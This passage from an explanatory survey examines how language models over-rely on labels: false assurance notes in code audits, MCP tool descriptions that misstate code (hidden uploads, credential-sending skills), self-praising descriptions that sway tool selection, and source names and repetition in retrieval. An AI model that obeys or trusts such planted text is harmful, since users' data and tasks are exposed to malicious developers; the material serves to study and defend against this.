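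Evidence from other tasks fits this conclusion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompts designed to change a model's bias mainly moved its threshold and changed d′ by only 0.14 on average. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports a similar pattern in refusals of unsafe requests.

However, most models in the code experiment could barely tell vulnerable functions from patched ones to begin with. Under the neutral prompt, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of the patched ones, and Mistral Small 3 flagged patched functions slightly more often than vulnerable ones. If a model's verdict doesn't depend on which version it sees, anything that changes the verdict must move both rates together. The study is therefore good evidence that these cues don't make a poor reviewer better,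 but much weaker evidence that they don't reduce a good reviewer's ability to tell the versions apart.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 distinguished vulnerable functions from patched ones a little better, flagging 73.1% of the vulnerable functions and 63.5% of the patched ones. When the prompt warned of the damage from missed vulnerabilities, it flagged both at nearly the same rate (67.1% and 67.3%). This is one result picked from a dozen for that model and may be chance, but if the change is real, a slope fitted to all 48 combinations would hide it.

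### Why the paired test is so hard

Newer models also do badly on such pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs. Four of them gave these results:

| Model | Right (flagged only the vulnerable version) | Flagged both | Cleared both | Backwards (flagged only the patched version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
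| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% |

Even the share of pairs a model gets right is misleading by itself. A program that flagged 70% of functions at random would get 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of pairs right, more than Opus 4.8 does, but it would also get 21% backwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of backwards pairs from the share of right ones. The difference is 15.8 points for Opus and 9.5 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. For 37 of the 68 models, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

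Vulnerable and patched versions of a function are hard to tell apart partly because they are nearly identical. In *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), a small model trained to score functions for risk ranked a vulnerable function above an unrelated non-vulnerable one 73% of the time, but above its own patched version only 56% of the time. A one-token fix can leave the score almost unchanged, and whether that token matters may depend on code outside the function.

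The models' internal activations may still reflect the patch. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained classifiers on the activations of six small open models. In pairs of equal length, these classifiers ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one 78% of the time, compared with 64% for a classifier that saw only the words in the code. The models' own verdicts did so 50% to 57% of the time. The classifiers trained on activations partly relied on recognising code that a patch adds, which is easier than judging whether the function is safe.

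### When a change in readiness is justified

A model can become less ready to object without relying too much on the label. In the earlier calculation with the "audited" tag, a reliable tag lowered the odds of a vulnerability for every file that carried it. A reviewer who used the tag correctly would therefore flag fewer files, both vulnerable and safe, which is the same pattern that a drop in readiness produces.

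Shahriar and colleagues consider and reject this possibility. They argue that knowing a junior developer wrote the code might justify a closer look, but a closer look at sound code would find nothing, so false alarms shouldn't rise. This argument holds only if reading the code is enough to tell whether it is sound. A reviewer who is still unsure after reading should be quicker to flag code from a less reliable author, and some of that code will be sound. The paper has better evidence in the models' explanations, which often named flaws that didn't exist. A model that flags code because of its author ought to give that reason instead.

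Whether a shift is too large depends on how reliable the label is, which none of the prompts stated. *Represented but misread* came closer by telling models a base rate (how common one answer was) before they judged texts. Models with only basic text-prediction training adjusted too little, while the versions of Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 2 with further training adjusted by more than the study's benchmark.

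### False claims about particular lines

Liu and Gao's main experiment tested whether the labels' effect comes entirely from changing how readily models object. It used 916 pairs of functions from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies, and 16,572 audits. The labels were notes from an analysis program that the researchers wrote. For each risky operation in a function, such as reading from an array, the notes listed the checks that protected it and any protections it lacked.

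The researchers gave the models the same functions under six conditions:

| Notes supplied | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | Vulnerable and patched |
| All the true notes | Vulnerable and patched |
| True notes on the operations that the fix affects | Vulnerable and patched |
| True notes on other operations | Vulnerable and patched |
| False assurance: a missing check is present | Vulnerable only |
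| False alarm: a check is missing although the code has it | Patched only |

In one pair, for example, the fix made the function reject negative index values. The vulnerable version came with a false assurance that this check already existed at a specific line number, but that line contained only a return statement.

The first four conditions show whether true notes help. They barely did: supplying all of them raised accuracy by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. The central comparison is between false notes and true notes about the same operations. These are the results for the first four configurations:

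| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, true notes | With false assurance | Patched functions cleared, true notes | With false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate by 11 points. Deepseek-v4-pro's rate fell by 14 points, but on only 29 functions, too few for the drop to be significant. When the same test was later run on seven newer models, detection fell significantly in four: by 19 points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and in two of the first four they significantly raised it.

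Accuracy is an awkward measure here, because a model that flags almost everything will keep flagging vulnerable functions whatever the notes claim. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe verdict | false assurance) − P(safe verdict | true notes), on vulnerable functions

alarm shift = P(vulnerable verdict | false alarm) − P(vulnerable verdict | true notes), on patched functions

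asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Deepseek-chat judged 83 vulnerable functions with both kinds of note. The false assurance changed about eight correct verdicts to "safe" and corrected one wrong verdict, giving an assurance shift of roughly 7/83, or +0.08. On 67 patched functions, the false alarm corrected eight wrong verdicts and made no correct verdicts wrong, giving an alarm shift of −8/67, or about −0.12. The asymmetry is about +0.20.

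If the notes only changed how readily a model flags code, assurances would make it flag less and alarms would make it flag more. If ten verdicts in every hundred followed the assurance and ten followed the alarm, both shifts would be +0.10 and the asymmetry would be zero. A model might also give assurances more weight than alarms, which would make the asymmetry positive. But the alarm shift would still be zero or more, because greater readiness to flag can't make a model clear more code. The measured alarm shift averaged −0.10 in the first four configurations and −0.06 in the seven newer models.

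Liu and Gao acknowledge that a model already flagging most functions can't move much further toward "vulnerable", which affects the size of the asymmetry. That limit would hold the alarm shift near zero, but it can't explain a negative shift either. And deepseek-chat had plenty of room to follow the false alarms, since it flagged only about a third of the patched functions when it had true notes.

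The models' written answers instead fit Liu and Gao's "failure to look" explanation. Deepseek-chat disputed the false note in 80% of its answers when the note was an alarm, but in only 28% when it was an assurance. For Kimi K3, the figures were 61% and 24%. The explanation also accounts for the negative alarm shift, since a model that looks for the check usually finds it and clears the function. Qwen-plus was an exception. It disputed 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms, and in this test false assurances hardly affected its verdicts.

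Liu and Gao devised the asymmetry measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, where it averaged +0.13, so they wrote down a prediction before testing the seven newer models. Across those seven, the asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six. No outside party recorded the date of the prediction, but Liu and Gao published the analysis script and every model's responses.

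The 19-point drop is the largest in the range. Across all the functions the researchers ran each model on, false assurances lowered detection by 8 points for both deepseek-chat and qwen-plus. Some of that drop may come from losing a correct warning, because the true notes on a vulnerable function usually mention the missing check, and the false assurance replaces them. True notes on the relevant operations had raised deepseek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, though that gain could be due to chance.

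The models may also resist false alarms because they distrust warnings in general, whether or not they are true. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it rejected 45% of the true warnings. But general distrust wouldn't explain why the model cleared more patched functions when given a false alarm than when given a true note about the check that protects them.

### General verdicts and specific claims

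The two experiments found opposite effects on the false alarm rate. In Shahriar and colleagues' test, an earlier "vulnerable" verdict raised the rate for six of the eight models, by 32 points for Sonnet 4.6. The false alarms in Liu and Gao's experiment tended to lower it.

One likely reason is that a general verdict gives a model nothing specific to check. A model can't refute "an automated analysis marked this vulnerable" by reading one line, whereas "this access has no lower bound" points to the code to check. If so, general labels mostly change how readily a model objects, while specific claims also change which parts of the code it examines.

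The answer format may matter as much. Shahriar and colleagues told the models to give a verdict immediately, with no visible reasoning and an explanation of at most ten words. They acknowledge that the limit may have constrained the models' reasoning. Liu and Gao told theirs to work step by step and cite line numbers. A model that must answer at once has little chance to check any label. Names and altered code also did more harm when models answered directly.

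The two studies had no models in common, so differences between models could contribute too. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same models both kinds of alarm in both answer formats. If specificity is what matters, a bare "vulnerable" verdict should still raise false alarms when the models reason at length. If the format is what matters, most of that effect should disappear.

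## Tool descriptions, where the model sees only the label

Unlike a model reviewing code, an agent choosing a tool usually can't see the code and sees only a name, a description and a list of inputs, all written by the tool's developer.

### How an agent picks a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A *server* is a program that offers one or more tools, and the *host* is the application the user talks to. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, set out what happens between a request and an answer:

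1. The host asks each server what tools it has. The server replies with each tool's name, its description and its *parameter schema*, a formal list of the inputs it accepts.
2. The user makes a request.
3. The host passes the request to the model together with the details of every available tool, and indicates which server each one belongs to.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
5. The host sends the call to the server, which runs its code.
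6. The host returns the result to the user, typically after passing it back through the model.

In simplified form, the model might see an email tool like this:

```
name:         send_email
description:  Send a new email.
inputs:       to       (text, required)
              subject  (text, required)
              body     (text, required)
```

A developer could attach this definition to code that only sends an email, or to code that also copies the email to a stranger. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a description matches the code.

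### What over-reliance means here

Most wrong choices at this stage are not over-reliance as defined earlier, because the agent has no content to check before the call.

The agent can still give a label too much weight. As with the "audited" tag, it should give no weight to a claim that developers of bad tools are as likely to make as developers of good ones. It can also overlook a conflict within the label, for example by choosing a tool whose schema has no parameter for something the user asked for.

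The schema deserves more trust than the description in one respect, because a server can enforce the schema, while a description such as "Send a new email." doesn't restrict what the tool does. If the server rejects any input that the schema doesn't list, a tool whose schema has no `cc` field can't copy anyone in on an email.

How much an agent should rely on a label alone also depends on what could go wrong. An unconfirmed description is enough for looking up the weather, but before deleting files, the agent should ask the user, read the tool's source if it can, or try the tool on something harmless.

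### Which parts of the label move the choice

Models have strong preferences even among tools that do the same job. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools, with 100 requests per group, and rotated the order of the tools. A model with no preference would pick each tool 20% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have had to switch tools in 37% of its choices to use them all equally. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's choices depended less on the tool itself (25%) and more on its position in the list (50%). The strongest predictor of how often models chose a tool was how closely its name and description matched the meaning of the request.

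Real tools differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is responding to. Li and colleagues therefore changed one field at a time. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026. The tasks were sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue or a pull request on GitHub, with 50 requests for each. They gave the models two, three or five tools that were identical except for one field (the server name, tool name, description or parameter schema) and a random two-letter suffix that distinguished the servers.

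For the names and schemas, one version used a form common among real tools and the other a rarer form. For descriptions, one version briefly stated what the tool does and the other also explained its inputs. To separate the effect of these changes from the effect of list order, the researchers fitted a *conditional logit* model, which gives every tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

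P(model picks tool i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the common form or the fuller description and 0 otherwise, β is the advantage this gives, and γᵢ is the advantage of being in position i rather than last. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available tools, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model chooses between two tools, where having the common form adds β = 2 to a tool's score and being listed first adds 3. If the tool with the common form is listed second, it scores 2 against the other tool's 3, and the model picks it 27% of the time. If it is listed first, it scores 5 against 0, and the model picks it 99% of the time. The average over both orders is 63%, which makes the preference look weak, but without the position advantage the odds would be exp(2), or about 7 to 1, in its favor.

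These are the results with three tools. Each estimate covers one model on one task, and the pull request task counts twice because it used two styles of request.

| Field changed | Estimates distinguishable from zero | Of these, favouring the common form or fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 6 |

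The schema also had the largest effects. Among the estimates distinguishable from zero, its median size was 3.82, compared with 1.48 for server names. At equal positions, those correspond to odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1. (The schema row leaves out two cases in which a model chose the common form every single time, so that the formula had no finite solution.)

Tool names had little influence, unlike the function names in the code experiments, but the competing names here, such as `place_order` and `create_order`, were both accurate. When two order-placing tools differed only in name, all five models chose the first one listed 92% to 100% of the time. That does no harm if the tools are equivalent, and it makes sense if the host sorts its tools by relevance, but in this experiment a tool's position carried no information.

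When one of two email tools called its first input `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the input was called `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%, even though that word never appeared in the requests. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` implies an identifier such as a customer number, whereas the user had supplied an email address. If so, the choice was reasonable given the only evidence the models had. In a related test, the preference for `to` largely disappeared when both inputs had the same written explanation, with the models choosing the `to` tool in only 50% to 60% of trials.

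A requirement in the request could also override list order. Li and colleagues offered models two email tools, one of which had an extra, optional `cc` field. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the models mostly chose the first tool listed. When the request did mention it, all five models chose the tool with the `cc` field in every valid trial, even when that tool was listed second.

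The two findings conflict when the only tool that can copy someone in also uses the name `recipient_id`. Gemini and Qwen still chose that tool every time. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in 53% to 67% of trials, and otherwise picked the tool that couldn't do what the user had asked. This is the closest the study comes to over-reliance, because the models could see from the two schemas which tool had the field. A model might have reasoned that a tool that required an identifier would fail, and that an email without the copy was better than no email. In that case it should have told the user, but the experiment ended at the choice of tool, so it couldn't show whether the model would.

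The researchers turned the models' extended reasoning off or set it to the minimum. In several of the code experiments, misleading names did more harm to models that answered directly, so these preferences might also weaken with more reasoning.

### Claims of quality

A developer can also write in a tool's description that the tool is good. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, used 258 requests that each needed one tool. For each request, the researchers added a second tool that was identical except for an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders, and the order had a large effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in 77% and 0%.

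The table gives the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to be the most effective tool | 4.4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| A request to be used whenever possible | 3.0 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Both | 7.5 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| A claim to be actively maintained | 4.3 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |

The first three rows, with the original description as a control, make up the four-copy experiment suggested earlier for text that contains both a claim and a request. The claim and the request each had an effect alone, so the sevenfold increase comes partly from believing the claim and partly from obeying the request.

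The preference did no harm in this test because the two tools were the same, and a model has to break a tie somehow. But the preference was far stronger than a tiebreaker needs to be, and the developer of a worse tool can add the same sentence just as easily. A claim of active maintenance is slightly better evidence because anyone can compare it with the project's history, though the models had no history to look at.

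The pattern held across a wider set of ten models, including the reasoning model o4-mini. On average, the models correctly used the tools with this kind of self-praise in 82% of cases, and the originals in 7%. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Li and colleagues tested a later generation, but the fuller descriptions in their study only explained the inputs, with no claim that the tool was better than the alternatives. Their results therefore don't show whether newer models still favor tools with self-praising descriptions.

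Well-written descriptions attract models too. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a quality standard for tool descriptions and reports that a server meeting it received 72% of selections against equivalent competitors, compared with a baseline of 20%. In another experiment, accurate descriptions raised selection by 8.8%. The model can't check accuracy without seeing the code, so it must have responded to something in the wording. Wording is a sound basis for choosing only if carefully described tools also work better, which selection counts can't show.

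### How often descriptions are wrong

If nearly all tool descriptions were accurate, trusting them would rarely cause problems. Shi and colleagues checked the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 real Python servers. They counted a tool as inconsistent if its code did something other than what the description conveyed, or had effects the description left out.

The checker first collected each tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations, such as sending data over a network. It then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one prompt whether the description and the code were consistent, and in another whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, the checker used a third prompt to weigh the reasons given for each.

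The checker flagged 1,907 tools (9.93% of the total), and 775 servers (35%) had at least one flagged tool. But 2,170 tools had no usable description to compare, so it flagged 11.2% of the tools it could check. Many of the 2,170 may lack a description by accident, because the Python toolkit for building servers can take the description from a function's docstring, and a programmer who doesn't write one publishes a tool with no description.

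To test the checker, the researchers examined 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were consistent, and five of the passed tools were inconsistent. From this, the researchers calculate that the checker finds 97% of inconsistent tools. That is too high for the full collection, because flagged tools made up half the sample but only 11% of the tools checked. If the sample's 2.5% rate of inconsistency holds for all 15,123 passed tools, the checker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and found about 83% of the total. The share of inconsistent tools would then be closer to 13%, but this estimate is rough because it is based on only five missed cases.

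Real cases from the study show how varied the mismatches are:

| What the description promised | What the code did |
|---|---|
| Local weather forecasts | Looked up exchange rates |
| To ask the user before submitting an order to an exchange | Submitted it without asking |
| To "process some data" | Put two inputs into a fixed sentence |
| To save generated code to a file | Saved it and also changed the file's permissions |
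| To convert a PDF on the user's own machine | Uploaded the PDF to an outside service |

Of the inconsistencies, 75.2% concerned the tool's main function and the other 24.8% were undisclosed side effects. The most common type, at 35.4% of all cases, was a description that promised more than the code delivered. The total includes descriptions that were vague rather than false, so it isn't a count of false or malicious ones. Many of the inconsistencies probably come from features that developers planned but never built, or from code that changed while the description stayed the same.

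About 8% of the servers (183) accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. The figures give unused and popular tools equal weight, so a typical user's risk could be much lower or higher than 10%.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, asked a narrower question about *skills*, which are folders that give an agent written instructions and sometimes code to run. They examined 4,556 skills that contain code and found that 428 of them, or 9.4%, had security-relevant behaviour beyond what the instructions disclosed. In another 24.3%, the instructions were only less detailed than the code, for example mentioning a report but not the folder where the code saves it. The 9.4% leaves out tools whose descriptions overstate what they do, so its closeness to Shi and colleagues' figure is a coincidence.

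Of the 413 cases that the automated checker also caught, 212 involved code that read a credential, such as a password or access key, and sent it to an outside service. Some of these are less alarming because the instructions named the service, and a user who knows that such services require a key would expect the code to send one. In another 91 cases, the code passed the user's input or local files into commands that the computer then executed.

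Two of the researchers reviewed every skill without seeing each other's verdicts or the checker's, which should make the 9.4% more reliable than an automated count. But each reviewer took about nine working days, covering some 500 skills a day, or less than a minute per skill in an eight-hour day. At that speed they could easily have missed behaviour spread across several files, so the true share may be higher.

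Unlike a tool on a server, a skill has its code in the same folder as its instructions, so an agent that can open files can read the code before running it. An agent that trusts the instructions without reading the code is ignoring content it could have checked.

### Checking before installation

The user's company or the marketplace that lists the server could compare a tool's code with its description before an agent sees the tool. Both studies suggest that a model can do most of this checking.

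As in code review, the wording of the question greatly changed how readily the model reported a problem. On the 400 tools that Shi and colleagues labelled by hand, Sonnet 4.5 caught 47% of the inconsistent tools when asked only whether the description and code were consistent, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When asked only whether they were inconsistent, it caught all of them, with a false alarm rate of 26%. Asking both ways and settling the disagreements caught 97% of the inconsistent tools in this sample, with a false alarm rate of 4%.

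He and colleagues improved detection of undisclosed behaviour by giving the model a summary of a skill's code instead of the raw code. Their program extracts the security-relevant operations, such as reading a key or contacting a website, and traces whether data can pass from one to another. In a random sample of 300 skills, 38 had undisclosed behaviour. GPT-5 missed two of these with the summary and eight with the raw code. Most of the extra misses involved data moving between operations, which is easy to lose track of in a long file.

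Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute for checking a tool's description against its code. Shi and colleagues ran four of them on the 197 tools they had confirmed as inconsistent, and the best caught 50. The scanners look for dangerous code, so they can miss a tool with a false description if its code does something harmless, such as fetching exchange rates. The team's reconstruction of an earlier description checker, from *Don't believe everything you read* (2026), caught 90. Their new checker caught 192, but nearly all of the 197 tools were in the sample only because it had flagged them, which biases the comparison in its favor.

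*TRUSTDESC*, the defence that writes a new description from the tool's code, goes a step further by discarding the developer's description altogether.

A check before installation can also go out of date. The Model Context Protocol allows a server's list of tools to change, and a developer can change the code without changing the description. If the server runs on somebody else's machine, the user can't be sure that it runs the published code. A careful host would at least repeat the check when a description changes and hold back new tools until someone has looked at them.

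### Hints about risk

Besides its description, a tool can carry *annotations*, which are short standard statements about how risky it is. The host can use them to decide, for instance, whether to ask the user before making a call. There are four:

| Annotation | Assumed if absent | What the other value claims |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes things | It only reads |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive | It only adds |
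| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call may have further effects | Repeating a call is safe |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | It stays within a closed system |

Each annotation defaults to the worse case, so setting one can only make a host less cautious. The protocol therefore requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

One of the protocol's creators, Justin Spahr-Summers, asked during the original review what use a host could make of a flag it can't trust. The maintainers answer in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that it depends on who runs the server. A company can use annotations from its own internal servers to decide which tool calls need approval. A stranger's server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files, so the host should use that server's annotations at most to decide what to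 display. The maintainers recommend network controls or a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, to guarantee that a tool can't send data out.

According to the post, most hosts in practice trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinction. Trust then depends heavily on a decision the user may have based on the same description the model sees.

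The protocol also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps more when the approval prompt shows the call's actual inputs, because a prompt that only repeats the tool's description gives the user the same label the model saw. A user who sees the inputs can notice, for example, that the agent is about to send a whole document to a translation tool when only one paragraph needs translating.

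### What a call reveals

Once a tool has run, the agent can judge it by its output as well as its label. If the agent asked for the weather in Paris and received an exchange rate, it can discard the tool and try another. A tool's definition may also include a schema for its results. The protocol recommends that hosts check results against this schema, which would catch a missing temperature but not an incorrect one.

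Undisclosed side effects are harder to notice, because the result can be exactly what the agent requested. The PDF converter that uploads files to an outside service still returns the converted text. To catch the upload, somebody has to monitor the program as it runs, for instance by logging its network connections in a sandbox. A trial run can miss behaviour that occurs only with certain inputs, so logging doesn't replace reading the code.

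A tool's result, like its description, is text supplied by the server, and a model can trust it too much. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tested this with Claude Opus 5 on an artificial assignment task. When a tool result contained a false code, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials. When the same kind of claim appeared as an earlier statement by the assistant, the model adopted the code in none of the 22 scorable trials. Some difference is reasonable, since a tool is supposed to return information that the model doesn't have. But an agent that calls a tool to check its description, and then believes whatever comes back, is still relying on an unverified statement from the developer.

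## Source names on retrieved documents

Labels also matter when a model answers questions from documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a program searches a collection, such as the web or a company's files, for passages that match the user's question. It adds the best matches to the model's prompt, often with a source name or web address, and the model answers from them. This gives the model facts too recent or obscure for its training data. But the passages can contradict one another, and then the model has to choose which to rely on.

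A document's source is useful evidence about whether its claims are true, because a model can rarely tell that from the text alone. For example, if one passage gives a company's founding year as 1987 and another gives 1991, nothing in either sentence shows which is right. A function's name, by contrast, adds little once a model has read the function, because the code determines what the function does.

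Suppose an official register is right about founding years 95% of the time and a forum user 80% of the time. They disagree, and one of the two years is correct. If their errors are independent, the odds are 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80, or 4.75 to 1, in favour of the register. If a second forum user independently gives the same year as the first, the odds fall to 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. If the second user copied the first, the odds stay at 4.75 to 1. So a model should consider how reliable each source is and how many independent sources agree, ignoring copies.

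A source's name deserves little or no weight when:

- Nobody has authenticated it. Anyone can type a ministry's name at the top of a page. A web address recorded by the search program is better evidence, because the program knows where it fetched the page.
- The text refutes itself. If an official report claims that cases doubled but its own table shows a rise from 40 to 50, the ministry's name doesn't rescue the claim.
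- The source has no bearing on the question. A physicist's reputation doesn't make a claim about tax law more likely, and an author's nationality doesn't make an argument valid or invalid.

### Which sources models believe

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much source names influence models that have no other basis for choosing between conflicting facts. They used 373 fictional people, organisations, products and other entities, so that no model could know the facts from training. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's date of birth or an organisation's headquarters, to another plausible value, producing 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. The sources were also fictional and included government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

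The researchers tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and dated from 2024 or early 2025. Each model saw both tables and had to choose between two answers, A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability it gave to each answer, first without sources and then with them:

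source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

For example, suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. When the researchers attribute A's table to a government agency and B's to a social media user, the probability rises to 75%. The source preference is 20 percentage points in favour of the government. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference for A unrelated to the sources. A table's position can also affect a model's answer, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

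Every model preferred information with any type of named source to information marked "No source available". Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second and individuals last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

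It makes sense to trust a civil registry over a stranger about someone's date of birth. The models' preference for any named source over none is harder to defend, since a made-up username gives almost no reason to believe a fact. But the models may have taken "No source available" as a warning, which is different from seeing no label. The experiment can't be used to count errors, because there is no correct answer when two tables disagree about a fictional person.

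Offering the option "Can't be answered" can show whether models recognise that they are guessing. When Schuster and colleagues added it, most models rarely used it. The three OLMo 2 models gave it an average probability of 1.3% or less, with or without sources. Qwen2.5-32B was the most cautious, at 59% without sources and 46% with them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports a related weakness, that language models' confidence doesn't properly reflect how unreliable their evidence is.

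A model's stated opinion of a source also only partly predicts how it will use that source. The researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, making 195 comparisons across models and types of source. In 139 of these, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it was the opposite of the preference the model showed when given conflicting tables.

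### Repetition outweighs the source

The preference for government sources disappeared when a weaker source's table occurred twice. Schuster and colleagues set one government agency against social media users in three arrangements and measured how far each one changed the models' source preference:

| Evidence against the government's table | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, with the table printed once for each | 33.9 points |
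| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when the table containing it appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once with two users' names above it, they still preferred the government's answer.

This is nearly the opposite of what the calculation about the register supports. A second copy from the same user changed a great deal despite adding no evidence, while naming a second user, who may be a new witness, changed little. The first two rows of the table contain the same evidence in different layouts, so the gap of almost 28 points between them can't come from a judgement about how many people agree.

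Real search results often contain the same press release or news agency story on several sites. A RAG system that doesn't remove the duplicates could lead a model to prefer the most copied version of a fact over the best-sourced one. Asking the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training removed most of the effect in one small model. All of these models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. In several of the code experiments, misleading labels did less harm when models could reason first, and reasoning may also reduce the effect of repetition.

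### Whether models recognise reliable sources

Preferring better sources helps a model only if it can identify them. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this on 10,000 web domains with five open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3. It compared the models' ratings with PageRank, Google's measure of a site's importance, which counts the links to a site and gives more weight to those from important sites.

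In one test, models rated ten domains at a time, one from each level of PageRank. Given only the domain names, Qwen3-32B ordered them with a correlation of 0.74 to the PageRank order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When the researchers added text from each site, the correlation fell to 0.63. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.29.

Yao and colleagues suggest that long, varied texts draw a model's attention to surface features. But PageRank measures links rather than accuracy, so the result doesn't show that reading a site makes a model worse at judging its reliability. A model that rated a popular site lower because of its bad arguments would score worse. The researchers acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can have a lower PageRank than a mainstream news aggregator, and that some official sites score poorly because few other sites link to them.

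Their second experiment is more useful because it measured whether the ratings led to correct answers. The researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, and collected ten web pages for each. A model scored the pages, kept the highest-scoring ones and answered from those. The table shows the results when the model kept three pages.

| Model | Correct answers, all ten pages | Three most relevant pages | Three pages from the most authoritative sites |
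|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0% | 58.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8% | 41.7% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 55.0% | 71.8% |

When given all ten pages, the models did little better than guessing. Choosing pages by authority, which the models judged from the web address without seeing the page or the question, raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points. Reading fewer pages doesn't explain the gain, since choosing three pages by relevance made four of the five models less accurate.

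The test favours authoritative sources, because Yao and colleagues picked subjects in which obscure sites often give plausible wrong answers and deliberately mixed pages from sites with high and low PageRank. The same filter would discard a specialist's little-known page when that page was right. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a source label can be worth following, and that these models didn't make full use of it when given all ten pages.

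In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked them to classify each site as reliable or unreliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites on standards such as transparency and corrections.

The models identified 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates unreliable. They were less accurate on the sites it rates reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of those unreliable. All three models misclassified reliable right-leaning sites substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

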